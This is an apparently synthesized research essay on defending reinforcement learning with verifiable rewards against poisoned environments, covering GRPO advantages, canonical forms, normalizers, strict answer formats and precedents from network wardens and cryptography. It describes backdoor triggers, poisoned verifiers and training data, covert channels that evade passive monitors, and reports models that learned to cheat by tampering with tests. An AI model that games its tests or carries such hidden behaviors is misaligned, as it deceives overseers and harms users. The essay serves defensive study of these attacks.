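# Canonical outputs, minimal diffs and normalization as defenses against poisoned training environments

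## What does a passing grade leave unchecked, and how can a poison use it?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by having a program check each answer and using the result as the reward. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where checking takes little effort because a script can compare a final number with an answer key or run the model's code against a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, notes that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular and that most open reasoning models now depend on it.

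A passing grade covers only part of an answer. Tests for a function compare the values it returns, but they usually don't check how the code looks, which packages it imports or what else it does when it runs. Someone who can tamper with the training material can use these unchecked parts to teach the model an unwanted behavior while its scores stay normal. Such a deliberate change is called a *poison*. Developers can try to remove the unchecked variation by requiring a fixed answer format, rewriting answers into a standard form before grading, insisting on small code edits, or limiting which outside packages the code may import. No published experiment appears to have tested any of these defenses against a deliberately poisoned reinforcement learning environment, so most of the evidence for them comes from work done for other reasons.

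### One round of training

The *policy* is the model being trained. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output. The *verifier*, or grader, is the program (sometimes another language model) that determines whether an output earns reward. The *environment* consists of the tasks, files, tools and verifier.

A round begins with a prompt, say a programming task. The training software samples a group of answers from the policy, often eight or sixteen, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The most common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the rest of its group and computes an *advantage*:

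A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group's rewards. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The adjusted model generates the next group of answers.

Suppose four answers out of eight pass. The mean reward is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each passing answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failing answer gets −1. If seven had passed, each passing answer would get about +0.38 and the single failing answer about −2.65. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that round.

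In the four-of-eight case all four passing answers get exactly +1, however different they are from one another.

### Three ways to pass the same test

Take the task "write a function that returns the average of a list of numbers", with tests that call the function on a few lists and compare the results. All three of these pass:

```python
# A
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)

# B
import numpy as np
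def average(xs):
    return float(np.mean(xs))

# C
def average(xs):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        total += x
    with open("/tmp/average.log", "a") as f:
        f.write(str(xs) + "\n")
    return total / len(xs)
```

Version B uses NumPy, an outside library for numerical work. Version C has a longer layout and extra code that copies the input to a file. The copying could be a harmless debugging leftover, but in a payroll program it is a data leak. The differences among the three versions are *unchecked freedom*, meaning the ways two outputs can differ while the verifier gives both the same reward. The amount of unchecked freedom depends on the verifier. If the tests ran on a machine without a writable disk, version C would fail, while A and B would still receive the same reward.

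*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) defines the RLVR objective as the total probability that the policy puts on accepted answers. If A, B and C are all accepted, a policy that always writes A, one that always writes C and one that picks evenly among the three all reach the maximum value of 1, so the objective doesn't favor any of these policies over the others.

### Drift and reinforcement

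Freedom by itself does not teach the model, on average, to add the extra logging code if that code has no connection with reward. Suppose 50 out of 100 answers contain the code, and half of the answers pass whether or not they contain it. The 25 passing answers with the code contribute +25 and the 25 failing ones contribute −25, so the expected push toward adding it is zero.

Now suppose answers with the feature pass 60% of the time and answers without it pass 40% of the time. Thirty of the fifty answers with the feature pass, and twenty of the fifty without it. The overall pass rate is still one half, so each pass still counts +1 and each failure −1, but the average advantage is now +0.2 with the feature and −0.2 without it. Training will keep making the feature more common for as long as the difference in pass rates lasts.

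A formula from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, covers both cases. They derived it for correct and incorrect answers under an unreliable verifier, but the algebra holds for any two classes. If a share p of answers has the feature, the expected push on its log-odds is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (pass rate with − pass rate without) / std(r)

For p = 0.5 and the rates above, this comes to 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.1. For a feature that appears in one answer out of a hundred, it is about 0.004, roughly 25 times weaker, although the difference in pass rates is the same. For a feature that never appears in a sample, it is zero. An attacker can therefore strengthen the effect by tying the feature to reward or by making the policy produce it more often.

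A poison can subtly link reward to the choice of library without the verifier passing any wrong answers. If answers that use one library run a little faster, a tight time limit will fail them less often than the others.

Even when the expected push on a feature is zero, the feature can become more or less common by chance. Groups are small, and in a group of eight the answers with the feature may happen to do better than the others. Rad and colleagues compare this effect, which has no preferred direction, to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. They show that the typical fluctuation shrinks with the square root of the group size.

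The zero in the first example depends on treating the feature as a single quantity, which a failing answer lowers as much as a passing answer raises it. But a language model can also learn whole solutions separately. Failures then count only against the failing solutions, while passing solutions are only reinforced, and the one the policy samples most is reinforced most. Lochab and colleagues proved that under GRPO the expected gap between two correct solutions widens in proportion to the difference in their current probabilities. In a toy problem with three correct outputs, where they could see every probability, the policy settled on the correct output it had favored at the start. When all three started out equally likely, it settled on an arbitrary one.

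Language models show the same narrowing. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of problems with many valid solutions and a verifier that identifies which one the model gave. After RLVR, the correct answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model were less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training algorithms and five kinds of task. Before RLVR, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way; afterwards, the count fell to as low as 22. The benchmark is designed to exclude differences in superficial wording, so its results are only indirect evidence about layout or choice of library.

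*Echo Chamber* (2025) describes models pretrained on mixtures of sources with different answer styles. Reinforcement learning moved the model almost entirely to one source's style within the first pass over the training data. Accuracy rose most at the same time, so the model may have shifted because answers in that style passed more often, not because its style drifted.

Training often includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. In a simplified problem with several equally good strategies, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the policy collapses onto one strategy without the penalty but not with it. If the starting model is already poisoned, however, keeping the policy close to it offers little protection.

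The cleanest test of "no connection with reward" is to assign rewards at random, so that nothing in an answer can predict them. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that average behavior often changes under random rewards, although by the simple calculation it should stay the same. They trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 percentage points in arithmetic accuracy on average over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 2.9.

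The prompt also affected accuracy. The researchers trained a still later checkpoint, which started at 20.5% accuracy, on questions made of random tokens. Its best run reached 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem, but no evaluation rose above 23% without that instruction.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. One possible cause is clipping, which limits how much a single update can change an answer's probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping changes the spread of outputs under random rewards but provides no useful learning signal. Whatever the cause, independence from reward guarantees less in a real network than in theory, because the direction in which the model drifts depends on what it had already learned.

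Tying behavior to reward is still the stronger tool, and Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) come close to demonstrating a poisoned verifier in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers with a verifier that also rewarded any answer containing a chosen keyword, right or wrong. When the keyword was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then reasoned mostly correctly, and their accuracy leveled off below the normal result. When it was "python", they wrote imitation code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to almost nothing. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6%, respectively, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier.

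The outcome depended largely on how often the pattern appeared before training and on what Egashira and colleagues call its conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers with the pattern would have received from a perfect verifier. Rare patterns that tended to occur in wrong answers faded even though the verifier rewarded them, while those that tended to occur in right answers spread.

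This puts the defender at a disadvantage, because the patterns that spread most easily are the ones that fit easily into correct answers, and those are exactly what a passing grade leaves unchecked. However, Gupta and Joshi report that a keyword that triggered the false reward only half the time did not take hold, so the 60–40 calculation shows the direction of the effect but does not mean an attack would succeed.

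### Where a poison can enter

A task's text and accompanying files mostly affect what the policy samples. If every file in a sample project already imports a certain package, the model will tend to import it too. Task text is also the natural place for a *trigger*, an input feature that switches on a planted behavior, leaving the model to behave normally without it. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes such an attack, which needed only a small amount of poisoned data.

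Attacks on older forms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to control a robot or play a game, suggest that guarding the reward is not enough if the rest of the environment is untrusted. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) presents an attack by the supplier of a simulator, who neither changes the rewards nor sees them. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the attacker supplies only another agent for the victim to train with. Corrupting 3% of the training data that way was enough for a peak attack success rate above 90%. Neither result involves a language model.

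The verifier compares outputs against reference answers, so an attacker who edits those answers for selected tasks can make a wrong answer pass and a right one fail without touching any code. Changing the verifier gives more control, since one added condition can favor any feature the attacker chooses. Honest mistakes already enter at these points. Gupta and Joshi locate them in the reference labels, the step that extracts the final answer, the checker itself, and any access that lets the policy alter its own verifier. Ordinary verifiers make enough errors that a few deliberate ones can look accidental.

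Before reinforcement learning, developers often train the model to imitate worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning). Poisoning these examples raises the share p with which the policy starts. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) studied this for agents that browse the web and use software tools. In one setup, the attacker hid instructions in web pages or tool outputs to mislead the stronger model that was collecting the examples. On a set of retail tasks, this put 200 poisoned examples among 4,000 without the attacker touching the dataset. Across the paper's attacks, a small number of poisoned examples could make an agent leak confidential user information with over 80% success. The agents were trained by imitation, so the result shows how to poison the starting policy but not how RLVR would then change it.

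A different experiment, by Khalifa and colleagues, comes closer to that second question. As Gupta and Joshi recount it, six models first learned to imitate solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models still discovered the cheat, but their real performance only leveled off. The numbers are small, and cheating was rewarded in both cases, so the experiment is better evidence of how training reinforces an inherited habit than of drift.

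Anyone who uploads a public dataset that a developer later downloads is in a position to do any of this. So are suppliers of commercial environments, some of which are tiny companies. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company sells finance environments and counts four top US AI labs as customers. The article does not suggest any tampering, but it shows how few people can supply training material for several leading models. Insiders at the developer may also be able to edit tasks and verifiers directly.

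Attackers may have different aims, which require different amounts of freedom in the code. A vendor who wants models to recommend its package needs one import line. A thief needs a few lines that send data elsewhere, and a saboteur may need only a subtle weakness in code that otherwise works. The most ambitious aim is a model that quietly serves a particular person, company or state in whatever it does. It is much less clear that the unchecked part of a coding answer leaves enough room for an attacker to achieve that.

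## How does narrowing the accepted answers differ from adding another checker?

A developer who distrusts an environment can add a checker that searches answers for bad behavior, such as code that sends data over the network. The developer can instead narrow the set of answers that earn reward, which leaves an attacker fewer differences between answers to exploit. Adding a checker requires knowing what bad behavior looks like, while narrowing the set requires knowing which differences don't matter.

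### Counting the freedom

For a prompt x, let A_x be the set of outputs the verifier accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides this set into correct responses and accepted errors, which pass but fail the intended task. The training objective depends only on acceptance, so it treats both the same.

Two outputs y and z are equivalent, written y ~ z, if they differ only in ways that don't matter for the task. Equivalence sorts outputs into groups of interchangeable versions. In the averaging example, adding spaces around the division sign in version A produces an equivalent version. Version C, which contains the logging code, is equivalent to A if only returned values count, but not if effects on the disk also count. A person has to decide which effects count, because the tests can't settle it.

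A *normalizer* is a function n that rewrites an output and has two properties:

n(y) ~ y  
n(n(y)) = n(y)

The rewriting preserves everything that matters, and running it a second time changes nothing. An ideal normalizer would also give n(y) = n(z) whenever y ~ z, so that every group had exactly one *canonical form*. Real normalizers fall short. A code formatter can standardize quotation marks and spacing, but no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function, so some equivalent programs will always come out looking different. An output is canonical if the normalizer leaves it unchanged, so that n(y) = y.

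The remaining freedom, in bits, is log2 of the number of accepted variants. Suppose a solution involves ten independent two-way style choices, such as single or double quotes, tabs or spaces, and a trailing comma or none. That makes 2^10 = 1,024 accepted variants, or 10 bits. A formatter that fixes eight of these choices leaves four variants, or 2 bits, and one that fixes all ten leaves a single variant, or 0 bits.

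If the task also allows three different algorithms, there are 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 variants, or about 11.6 bits. The formatter removes the 10 bits of style but not the 1.6 bits of choice among algorithms.

The count is an upper limit on what an attacker could use, and the model's actual output may vary much less. A policy that already writes double quotes 99% of the time has one bit available there, but the entropy of its choice is only about 0.08 bits. The count also doesn't measure harm, because a vendor who wants its package imported needs to influence only the single bit that decides whether to import it.

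### Where the normalizer goes

A developer can use the same normalizer at four different points, with quite different effects.

The developer keeps the verifier's reward r(x, y) if the output y is already canonical, meaning n(y) = y, and otherwise sets it to 0, even if the answer is correct.

Normalizing only the verifier's copy changes the reward to r(x, n(y)). The verifier receives the normalized text, but the training software still updates the model on the original.

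*Training on the normalized text.* The software replaces y with n(y) before it updates the model.

*Normalizing at deployment.* The model trains as before, and a formatter rewrites its output before the user gets it.

Suppose a model writes eight correct answers, four with single quotes and four with double quotes, and a poisoned verifier passes only double quotes. Without a defense, the double-quote answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, so the model learns to write double quotes. If a formatter first converts the verifier's copies of the answers to double quotes, all eight pass. If it converts them to single quotes, all eight fail. Either way, every advantage is zero, so the model learns no preference about quotes from the verifier.

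However, the model's own quotes are still unconstrained. They can drift, follow the starting model's habits, or imitate the style of poisoned task files. Normalization also hides layout from the verifier only if the verifier receives nothing but the normalized copy. A verifier that can read the raw output from a log, or time how long the answer took to generate, can still reward differences that don't appear in that copy.

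Normalizing the verifier's copy of an output can even give the policy more freedom. *SuperRL* (2025) describes a "canonicalization layer" inside the reward computation for mathematics. It converts fractions to decimals, treats 2x + 4 and 4 + 2x as the same, and unifies variable names and units. A literal comparison might accept only "0.5", but the layer also accepts "1/2". This corrects false negatives, which are right answers that the verifier would have rejected, but it also gives the policy another way to be rewarded. If the output has no marked final answer, the software takes the last number it finds, whatever the surrounding text.

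Rejection has the opposite effect. With an honest verifier and single quotes as the canonical form, the four single-quote answers get +1 and the four others get −1. By the earlier formula for the expected push, this push is five times as strong as the one in the 60–40 example, and it lasts until nearly all answers use single quotes. The developer, like the attacker, links style to reward, but does so to remove a choice. If the verifier is poisoned in favor of double quotes, no answer can satisfy both rules, so the task has a pass rate of zero, which a developer is likely to notice.

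Training with rejection is hard to start from scratch, though. If a policy makes each of the ten style choices at random, only one output in 1,024 is canonical. A group of eight then contains a canonical answer less than 1% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from the other groups.

In GRPO, a small bonus for canonical style, separate from the reward for correctness, can give an incorrect answer as much advantage as a correct one. Suppose all eight answers in a group are incorrect, one of them is canonical, and the bonus is 0.2. The mean reward is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.066, so the canonical answer gets an advantage of about +2.65. A lone correct answer in a group of eight would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. Rewarding an answer only when it is both correct and canonical avoids this. Verma (2026),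 in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to RLVR on a few processors, likewise recommends gating rewards on correctness when a model exploits a reward with several parts.

Training on normalized text is the natural way to get past the cold start. This is simple during supervised fine-tuning, because the developer can run the formatter over the worked solutions before the model imitates them. Doing so also erases any style signal that an attacker put into those solutions, if the formatter covers it. Reinforcement learning is more awkward, because the update rule assumes that the policy generated the text it is learning from. The policy generated y, and it may give almost no probability to the normalized version, n(y). The software would at least have to recompute the probabilities, and the updates could become unstable.

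Normalizing a model's output at deployment protects whoever receives the rewritten text, but it doesn't change the model's habits, and anyone who runs the model without the formatter will still see them. A formatter also can't undo an action, so if an agent runs its code before the formatter rewrites it, the cleanup comes too late.

| Where the developer normalizes | Can a poisoned verifier reward style? | Does training narrow the model's own style? | What style does the user receive? |
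|---|---|---|---|
| Reject non-canonical outputs | No, only canonical outputs earn anything | Yes, on prompts like those in training | Mostly canonical |
| Verifier's copy only | No | No | Whatever the model writes |
| Training text | Yes, unless the verifier's copy is normalized too | Yes | Mostly canonical |
| Deployment | Yes | No | Canonical |

"Style" in the table means only the differences that the normalizer actually removes. How well real normalizers do this is a separate matter.

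### What an added checker has to know

Formally, rejecting non-canonical outputs is also a check, since the software tests whether n(y) = y. It differs from an ordinary added checker in how much it excludes and in what the developer must know to write it.

In the earlier example with 1,024 variants, a poison might use one of the ten style choices. A checker that bans one exact variant leaves 1,023, or about 9.999 bits. If the developer knows which choice the attacker is using, a checker can fix that choice and leave 9 bits. The formatter fixes all ten choices and leaves 0 bits, so the developer doesn't need to know which one the attacker picked.

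Moya and colleagues proved that a checker can't, in general, learn what to look for by watching training, however closely it watches. They imagine a monitor with a complete record of training, including every prompt, response and verdict, along with the model's parameters and gradients. They then compare a world where every accepted response is correct with one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training runs identically and produces records with the same distribution. Any monitor therefore raises alarms equally often in both worlds, and collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't change this.

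The theorem is about correctness, but its argument applies to any property that does not affect the verdicts. The record may show that half of the accepted programs write to a file, but not whether the developer should mind. That knowledge has to come from outside the record, and Moya and colleagues supply it through audits, which reveal whether selected accepted responses are correct.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but developers can still make useful guesses because they already know a good deal in practice. They don't need an audit to suspect a payroll function that copies salaries to a temporary file, and a checker for unexpected file access is well worth having.

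The theorem applies to narrowing too, since a wrong answer that the verifier accepts is still wrong after a formatter has tidied it. But narrowing gives the developer an easier question to answer, such as "Do quotation marks matter here?", and the answer doesn't depend on what the attacker is planning. The question is harder for choices of library, and for algorithms it may have no good answer, in which case an added checker is the only option left.

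### Precedents from network security

Network engineers faced a similar choice in the 1990s. Many organizations had installed intrusion detection systems, which scan incoming traffic for signs of attack. Attackers found they could send traffic that these systems would interpret one way and the receiving computer another.

*Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) describes an attacker who sends four one-letter pieces of text, each in two conflicting versions: n or r, i or o, c or o, e or t. Some computers keep the first version they receive and others keep the second, and some packets may expire before they arrive. The monitor therefore can't tell whether the receiver ended up with "nice", "root" (the name of the administrator account on Unix systems) or one of 14 other strings. It could track every possibility, but the number of possibilities doubles with each ambiguous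 piece.

Their solution was a *traffic normalizer*, a device that rewrites traffic before it reaches either the monitor or the receiver. In the example, it could keep the first version of each letter to arrive. This would leave one possible string instead of sixteen, reducing the ambiguity from 4 bits to zero.

The device must sit where both the monitor and the receiver get the cleaned-up traffic. If only the monitor got it, the receiver would still interpret the original, and the attack would work as before. Much the same happens when a developer normalizes only the verifier's copy, because the model still learns from the original text, which the verifier didn't check.

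Handley and colleagues went through the packet headers field by field, asking what values each field could take, how an attacker might use them and what a rewrite would break. They found more than 70 possible normalizations, some of which countered no known attack. For example, they recommended setting the padding at the end of a list of options to zero, even though receivers ignore it. They reasoned that removing "the degrees of freedom to express the attack" can stop an attack the defender has missed. The same reasoning is the main argument for narrowing answers in RLVR.

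They also had to choose between rejecting and rewriting. The specification requires one header bit to be zero, so they could have discarded any packet with that bit set. They preferred to clear the bit and let the packet through, because a future version of the protocol might use it, and connections would then degrade gently instead of breaking. The case for rewriting is weaker in training, because rewriting an answer for the verifier doesn't change what the policy wrote, whereas clearing the bit changes what the receiver gets.

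Their normalizations had drawbacks. Each packet carries a counter that limits how many routers it can pass through. Raising a low counter removes one ambiguity but breaks traceroute, a common diagnostic tool that depends on low values. They left such trade-offs to each site. They did not consider it a normalizer's job to prevent hidden messages in header fields, and they thought little could stop attackers who controlled the computers at both ends from communicating covertly.

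Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, built an *active warden*, a device that alters traffic to destroy any message hidden in it. They introduced *minimal requisite fidelity*, a degree of fidelity to the original signal that is high enough for users to accept but low enough to destroy covert communication. The warden can change anything users don't need.

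How thoroughly a warden can remove hidden channels depends on the material. Network headers have a specification that defines each field, so a warden can remove certain hidden channels completely. Images have no such specification, so a warden can only add noise and hope people don't notice it. Program layout resembles network headers because the programming language's definition determines which spaces matter. A written explanation is closer to an image. Nobody can list every way to rephrase a paragraph without changing its meaning, so a developer can't expect to normalize an explanation as thoroughly as program layout.

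A passive warden, unlike an active one, only watches, so it corresponds to an added checker. Murdoch and Lewis's *Embedding Covert Channels into TCP/IP* shows both how such a warden can succeed and how it can fail. Earlier tools had hidden encrypted data in the initial sequence number, a 32-bit value at the start of a connection that looks random but isn't entirely so. OpenBSD, for example, always set one particular bit to zero. A warden who knew how each operating system generated its numbers could therefore spot the forgeries.

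Murdoch and Lewis then designed a scheme whose numbers matched those of Linux and OpenBSD, so that a passive warden couldn't recognize them without a secret key. They note that an active warden can modify traffic "regardless of suspicion" and remove most or all data hidden at this level, although it would have difficulty doing this with images.

If a normalizer's rules are fixed, an attacker can learn which choices it removes and use the ones it leaves open, including choices among canonical answers. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes covert channels that adjust automatically to get around filters.

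### When only one output can pass

A theorem from cryptography covers the extreme case. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014), in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, studied *algorithm-substitution attacks*, in which an attacker secretly replaces a user's encryption program with one that tries to leak the user's secret key. The replacement's ciphertexts (encrypted messages) must still decrypt correctly, or the user will notice.

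Most encryption programs make a random choice for each message, so many different ciphertexts decrypt to the same text. The attacker can exploit this as follows:

1. The replacement program looks up the next bit of the user's key.
2. It considers the random choices available for the current message and the ciphertext that each would produce.
3. A secret function, known only to the attacker, assigns 0 or 1 to every ciphertext. The program picks at random among the choices whose ciphertext gives the required bit.
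4. The attacker intercepts the ciphertext, applies the function and reads off the bit.

After 128 messages, the attacker has a complete 128-bit key. Every message has decrypted normally, and Bellare and colleagues proved that even someone who holds the user's key can't detect the bias without the attacker's secret. The attack works with as little as 7 bits of randomness per message. Bellare and colleagues call the underlying problem the "danger of choice".

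Their defense requires *unique ciphertexts*, meaning that for any given key, message, accompanying data and state of the decryption program, at most one ciphertext decrypts to the message. They proved that a replacement program whose outputs always decrypt correctly then gives the attacker an advantage of exactly zero, because it must produce the same ciphertext as the honest program.

Even if the honest program is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same ciphertext for the same inputs, the decryption program might accept other ciphertexts that a replacement could use. Similarly, a developer can make a language model deterministic by always taking its most probable next token, but this doesn't shrink A_x. A poisoned model could write version C every time and still pass.

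In RLVR, the theorem's condition is realistic only for narrow tasks, such as one where the entire output must be a particular integer and A_x therefore has a single member. For almost any programming task, a formatter leaves at least one accepted output for every algorithm. The theorem also excludes timing and the rest of the communication system, so a program could still leak a key through pauses between messages. An agent's running time and its actions before its final answer are similar gaps.

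A more serious weakness is that the proof requires correct decryption for *every* message. Suppose the replacement program encrypts correctly unless the message equals a secret 128-bit string, when it attaches the user's key to the ciphertext. Testing q messages without knowing the string finds the fault with probability at most q/2^128, which is effectively zero. An attacker who can get that one message encrypted obtains the key. If the definition permits even this tiny rate of failure, no practical encryption scheme satisfies it, with or without unique ciphertexts.

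Unique ciphertexts still help against this attack, but someone has to check them during use. Anyone with the key and the message can compute the single correct ciphertext and compare it with what the program sent. This exposes the incorrect output when it occurs, although no practical amount of testing beforehand would have found it.

A rare trigger creates the same problem for a trained model. Rejecting non-canonical outputs during training constrains the model only on the training prompts, and a planted behavior can appear only on a prompt that no test includes. Training scores may not reveal it either. *Backdoors in RLVR* reports that its backdoor had almost no effect on training performance. A developer should therefore also run the normalizer, or at least the test n(y) = y, after deployment. This is weaker than the cryptographic check because nobody has the one correct answer to compare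 against. It catches a triggered behavior only if the output departs from the canonical form.

### Who sets the canonical form

In the network and cryptographic precedents, the potential attacker doesn't write the rules. The receiving site installs the traffic normalizer, and public specifications define most of the rules it enforces. In the encryption theorem, the attacker replaces the encryption program, but the original decryption program still determines what counts as valid. If the attacker could replace both, the guarantee would no longer hold.

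If whoever writes an environment also supplies its normalizer, the normalizer can carry a poison in at least three ways, even if it leaves the model no freedom.

The author can choose a harmful canonical form. If every average must be computed with a certain package, rejecting all other answers will teach the model to import that package every time. Without the normalizer, the author would have had to build a subtle link between the package and reward.

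Whoever defines the canonical form can also vary it from task to task. With ten two-way choices, they can encode 10 bits in each task, or 10,000 bits over a thousand tasks. For example, the form might include a logging line only when the prompt mentions payroll, which would make "payroll" a trigger. Every rewarded answer would be canonical, and the model would have no choice about its form.

Finally, the author can declare harmful differences irrelevant. A normalizer that strips "debugging code" from the verifier's copy would make version C very similar to version A before the tests run. Any check for file access on the cleaned copy would find nothing, but the model would still learn from the original.

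The developer should therefore choose the normalizer, fix its version before seeing the tasks, and apply the same rules to every supplier. A widely used public formatter is a good candidate. Its maintainers could be compromised too, but they would struggle to target one developer's training without affecting many other users, some of whom would probably notice.

A single rule for everyone will sometimes be wrong. Tabs and spaces are interchangeable in many languages, but Makefiles, which tell a computer how to build a program, normally require tabs. The environment's author is often the one who knows this. As a compromise, the developer can write a short menu of rule sets and let each author pick one for the whole environment. With eight rule sets, the author gets 3 bits of choice per environment instead of 10 per task, and the developer can review all eight in advance.

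None of this protects against an insider who can edit the developer's normalizer. Central control makes that attack more valuable, because a single change would reach every environment.

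## What do required answer formats rule out, and what do they leave open?

The most common way to narrow what the verifier accepts is to require answers in a fixed form, such as a single number in a marked place. Developers who train on mathematics already do this, because a script has to find the answer before it can grade it. The amount of protection depends on how they impose the format and how much of the output it covers.

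### Imposing a format

The simplest method is to state the format in the prompt and reject everything else. *TongSearch-QR* (2025), which trains models to reason about search queries, requires the reasoning and the answer to be in separate pairs of tags. An output that fails the format check gets a reward of −1 and no further grading. Rejection can also happen without a special rule. In *InftyThink+* (2026), the model reasons in rounds, and software must parse each round to build the next prompt, so a malformed output never reaches a final answer. The paper calls a separate format reward largely redundant in that setting and warns that it could favor template matching over better reasoning.

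Other developers add a separate reward for format. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) weights accuracy at 0.9 and format at 0.1. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) gives 1.0 for a correct answer and at most 0.75 for format, so correctness always counts for more. As with the style bonus discussed earlier, this cap fails under GRPO when no answer in the group is correct.

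A format reward can also be easy to satisfy. *SATQuest* (2025) includes one that measures the share of the output inside the required template. If 100 of 1,000 characters are outside it, the score is 0.9. But the template allows any text between the reasoning tags, so moving those 100 characters there restores the full score.

*Constrained decoding* enforces the format while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which software converts into a probability. *XGrammar-2* (2026) explains that constrained decoding first checks the tokens against a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text. It then sets the score of any token that would break the rules to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Suppose the model gives 45% to "19", 15% to "20" and 40% to "The".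 If the grammar allows only integers, the probability of "The" falls to zero and the other two rise to 75% and 25%.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decode-Time Grammars*, point out that this controls what the software can emit but doesn't guarantee that the result is correct. They measure the remaining freedom by summing log2 of the number of permitted tokens at each step. Three free digits, one token each, leave about 10 bits. In one of their examples, a field that accepted any variable name allowed 32,451 first tokens, or about 15 bits for that token alone. Their system restricts such a field to names that already exist in the program. That helps against poisoning only if the attacker didn't write the program, since otherwise the list may include the attacker's names.

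Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, derive how masking changes the probability of a complete answer y that the grammar permits:

P_masked(y) = P(y) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

Here Z_t is the total probability the model gave to permitted tokens at step t. Z_t is at most 1, so masking never makes a permitted answer less likely, provided the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues apply this to correct answers, but the same algebra applies to a poisoned answer that fits the grammar.

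Masking also teaches the model less than rejection does, because malformed outputs never enter the group and so never receive a negative advantage. If the developer removes the mask at deployment, the model may go back to producing malformed outputs.

### From a boxed expression to an integer

In mathematics, developers often ask models to put the answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame. The verifier in *Structure Over Scale* finds the last box in the output and uses a mathematics library to compare its contents with the reference answer. It treats 1/2 as equal to 0.5, and x + y as equal to y + x. The model can therefore choose among equivalent expressions inside the box, and the accuracy check ignores everything outside it.

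A JSON schema is more common when another program will read the output. JSON is a text format made up of named fields, and a schema lists the allowed fields and the type of each. A schema with a single integer field leaves little room for variation, but adding a "comment" field that accepts any string makes room for a whole essay. An output can also match the schema and still be wrong, which *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes as "wrong answer, valid schema".

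*DAPO* (2025), an open reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, converts its mathematics answers to integers. The developers wanted fewer grading errors and found it hard to write rules that could parse every kind of formula. A language model identified the form of each original answer, rewrote the question to ask for an integer, and worked out that integer. The resulting dataset has about 17,000 problems. An answer gets +1 if it matches the reference and −1 otherwise.

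The paper's example asks for the smallest x that satisfies

x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0

and gives the answer as 11 − 2√6. The rewritten question says that the answer has the form k − m√n, with k, m and n integers, and asks for k + m + n. The new reference answer is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

The original answer is wrong. Completing the square gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, so the smallest x is 11 − √72, or 11 − 6√2. By coincidence, 11 + 6 + 2 is also 19, so after conversion the right and wrong expressions earn the same reward and cannot be told apart from the integer alone.

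The rewritten question can also make the verifier reject correct work. It doesn't require the square root to be in simplest form, so a model could write 11 − 1√72 and correctly report 84, which the verifier would mark wrong. The conversion needs its own canonical form, such as a rule that n has no square factor greater than 1. And because a language model rewrites each question, the conversion is another step where errors or tampering can occur.

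### What a strict field keeps out

Suppose the answer field accepts only 0 or a string of digits that doesn't start with 0. The number 19 then has only one valid spelling, since "019", "+19" and "19.0" all fail. The field can't hold a link, a product name, an invisible marker or an instruction aimed at the next program, so none of these can reach that program if it reads only this field. An attacker might still send a signal through the choice of number when several are correct.

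A required answer format protects against poisoned environments only if the verifier rejects answers with extra content instead of searching them for a number. A lenient extractor that finds 19 in "19, see example.com" rewards the link along with the number.

Even a strict answer field covers only a tiny part of most outputs. DAPO allows responses of up to 20,480 tokens, but its correctness check covers only the final answer. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) shows that an attacker can use the unchecked text to poison training. The attacks targeted a decentralized form of GRPO in which several participants generate answers and share them for training. The reward required the right tags and final answer. A malicious participant supplied a quarter of the shared answers and added a fixed phrase at the start of the reasoning. Within about 40 training iterations, the honest participants'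 models were writing the phrase almost every time. A similar attack taught models to write that 2 and 2 make 5, with a success rate of around 90%.

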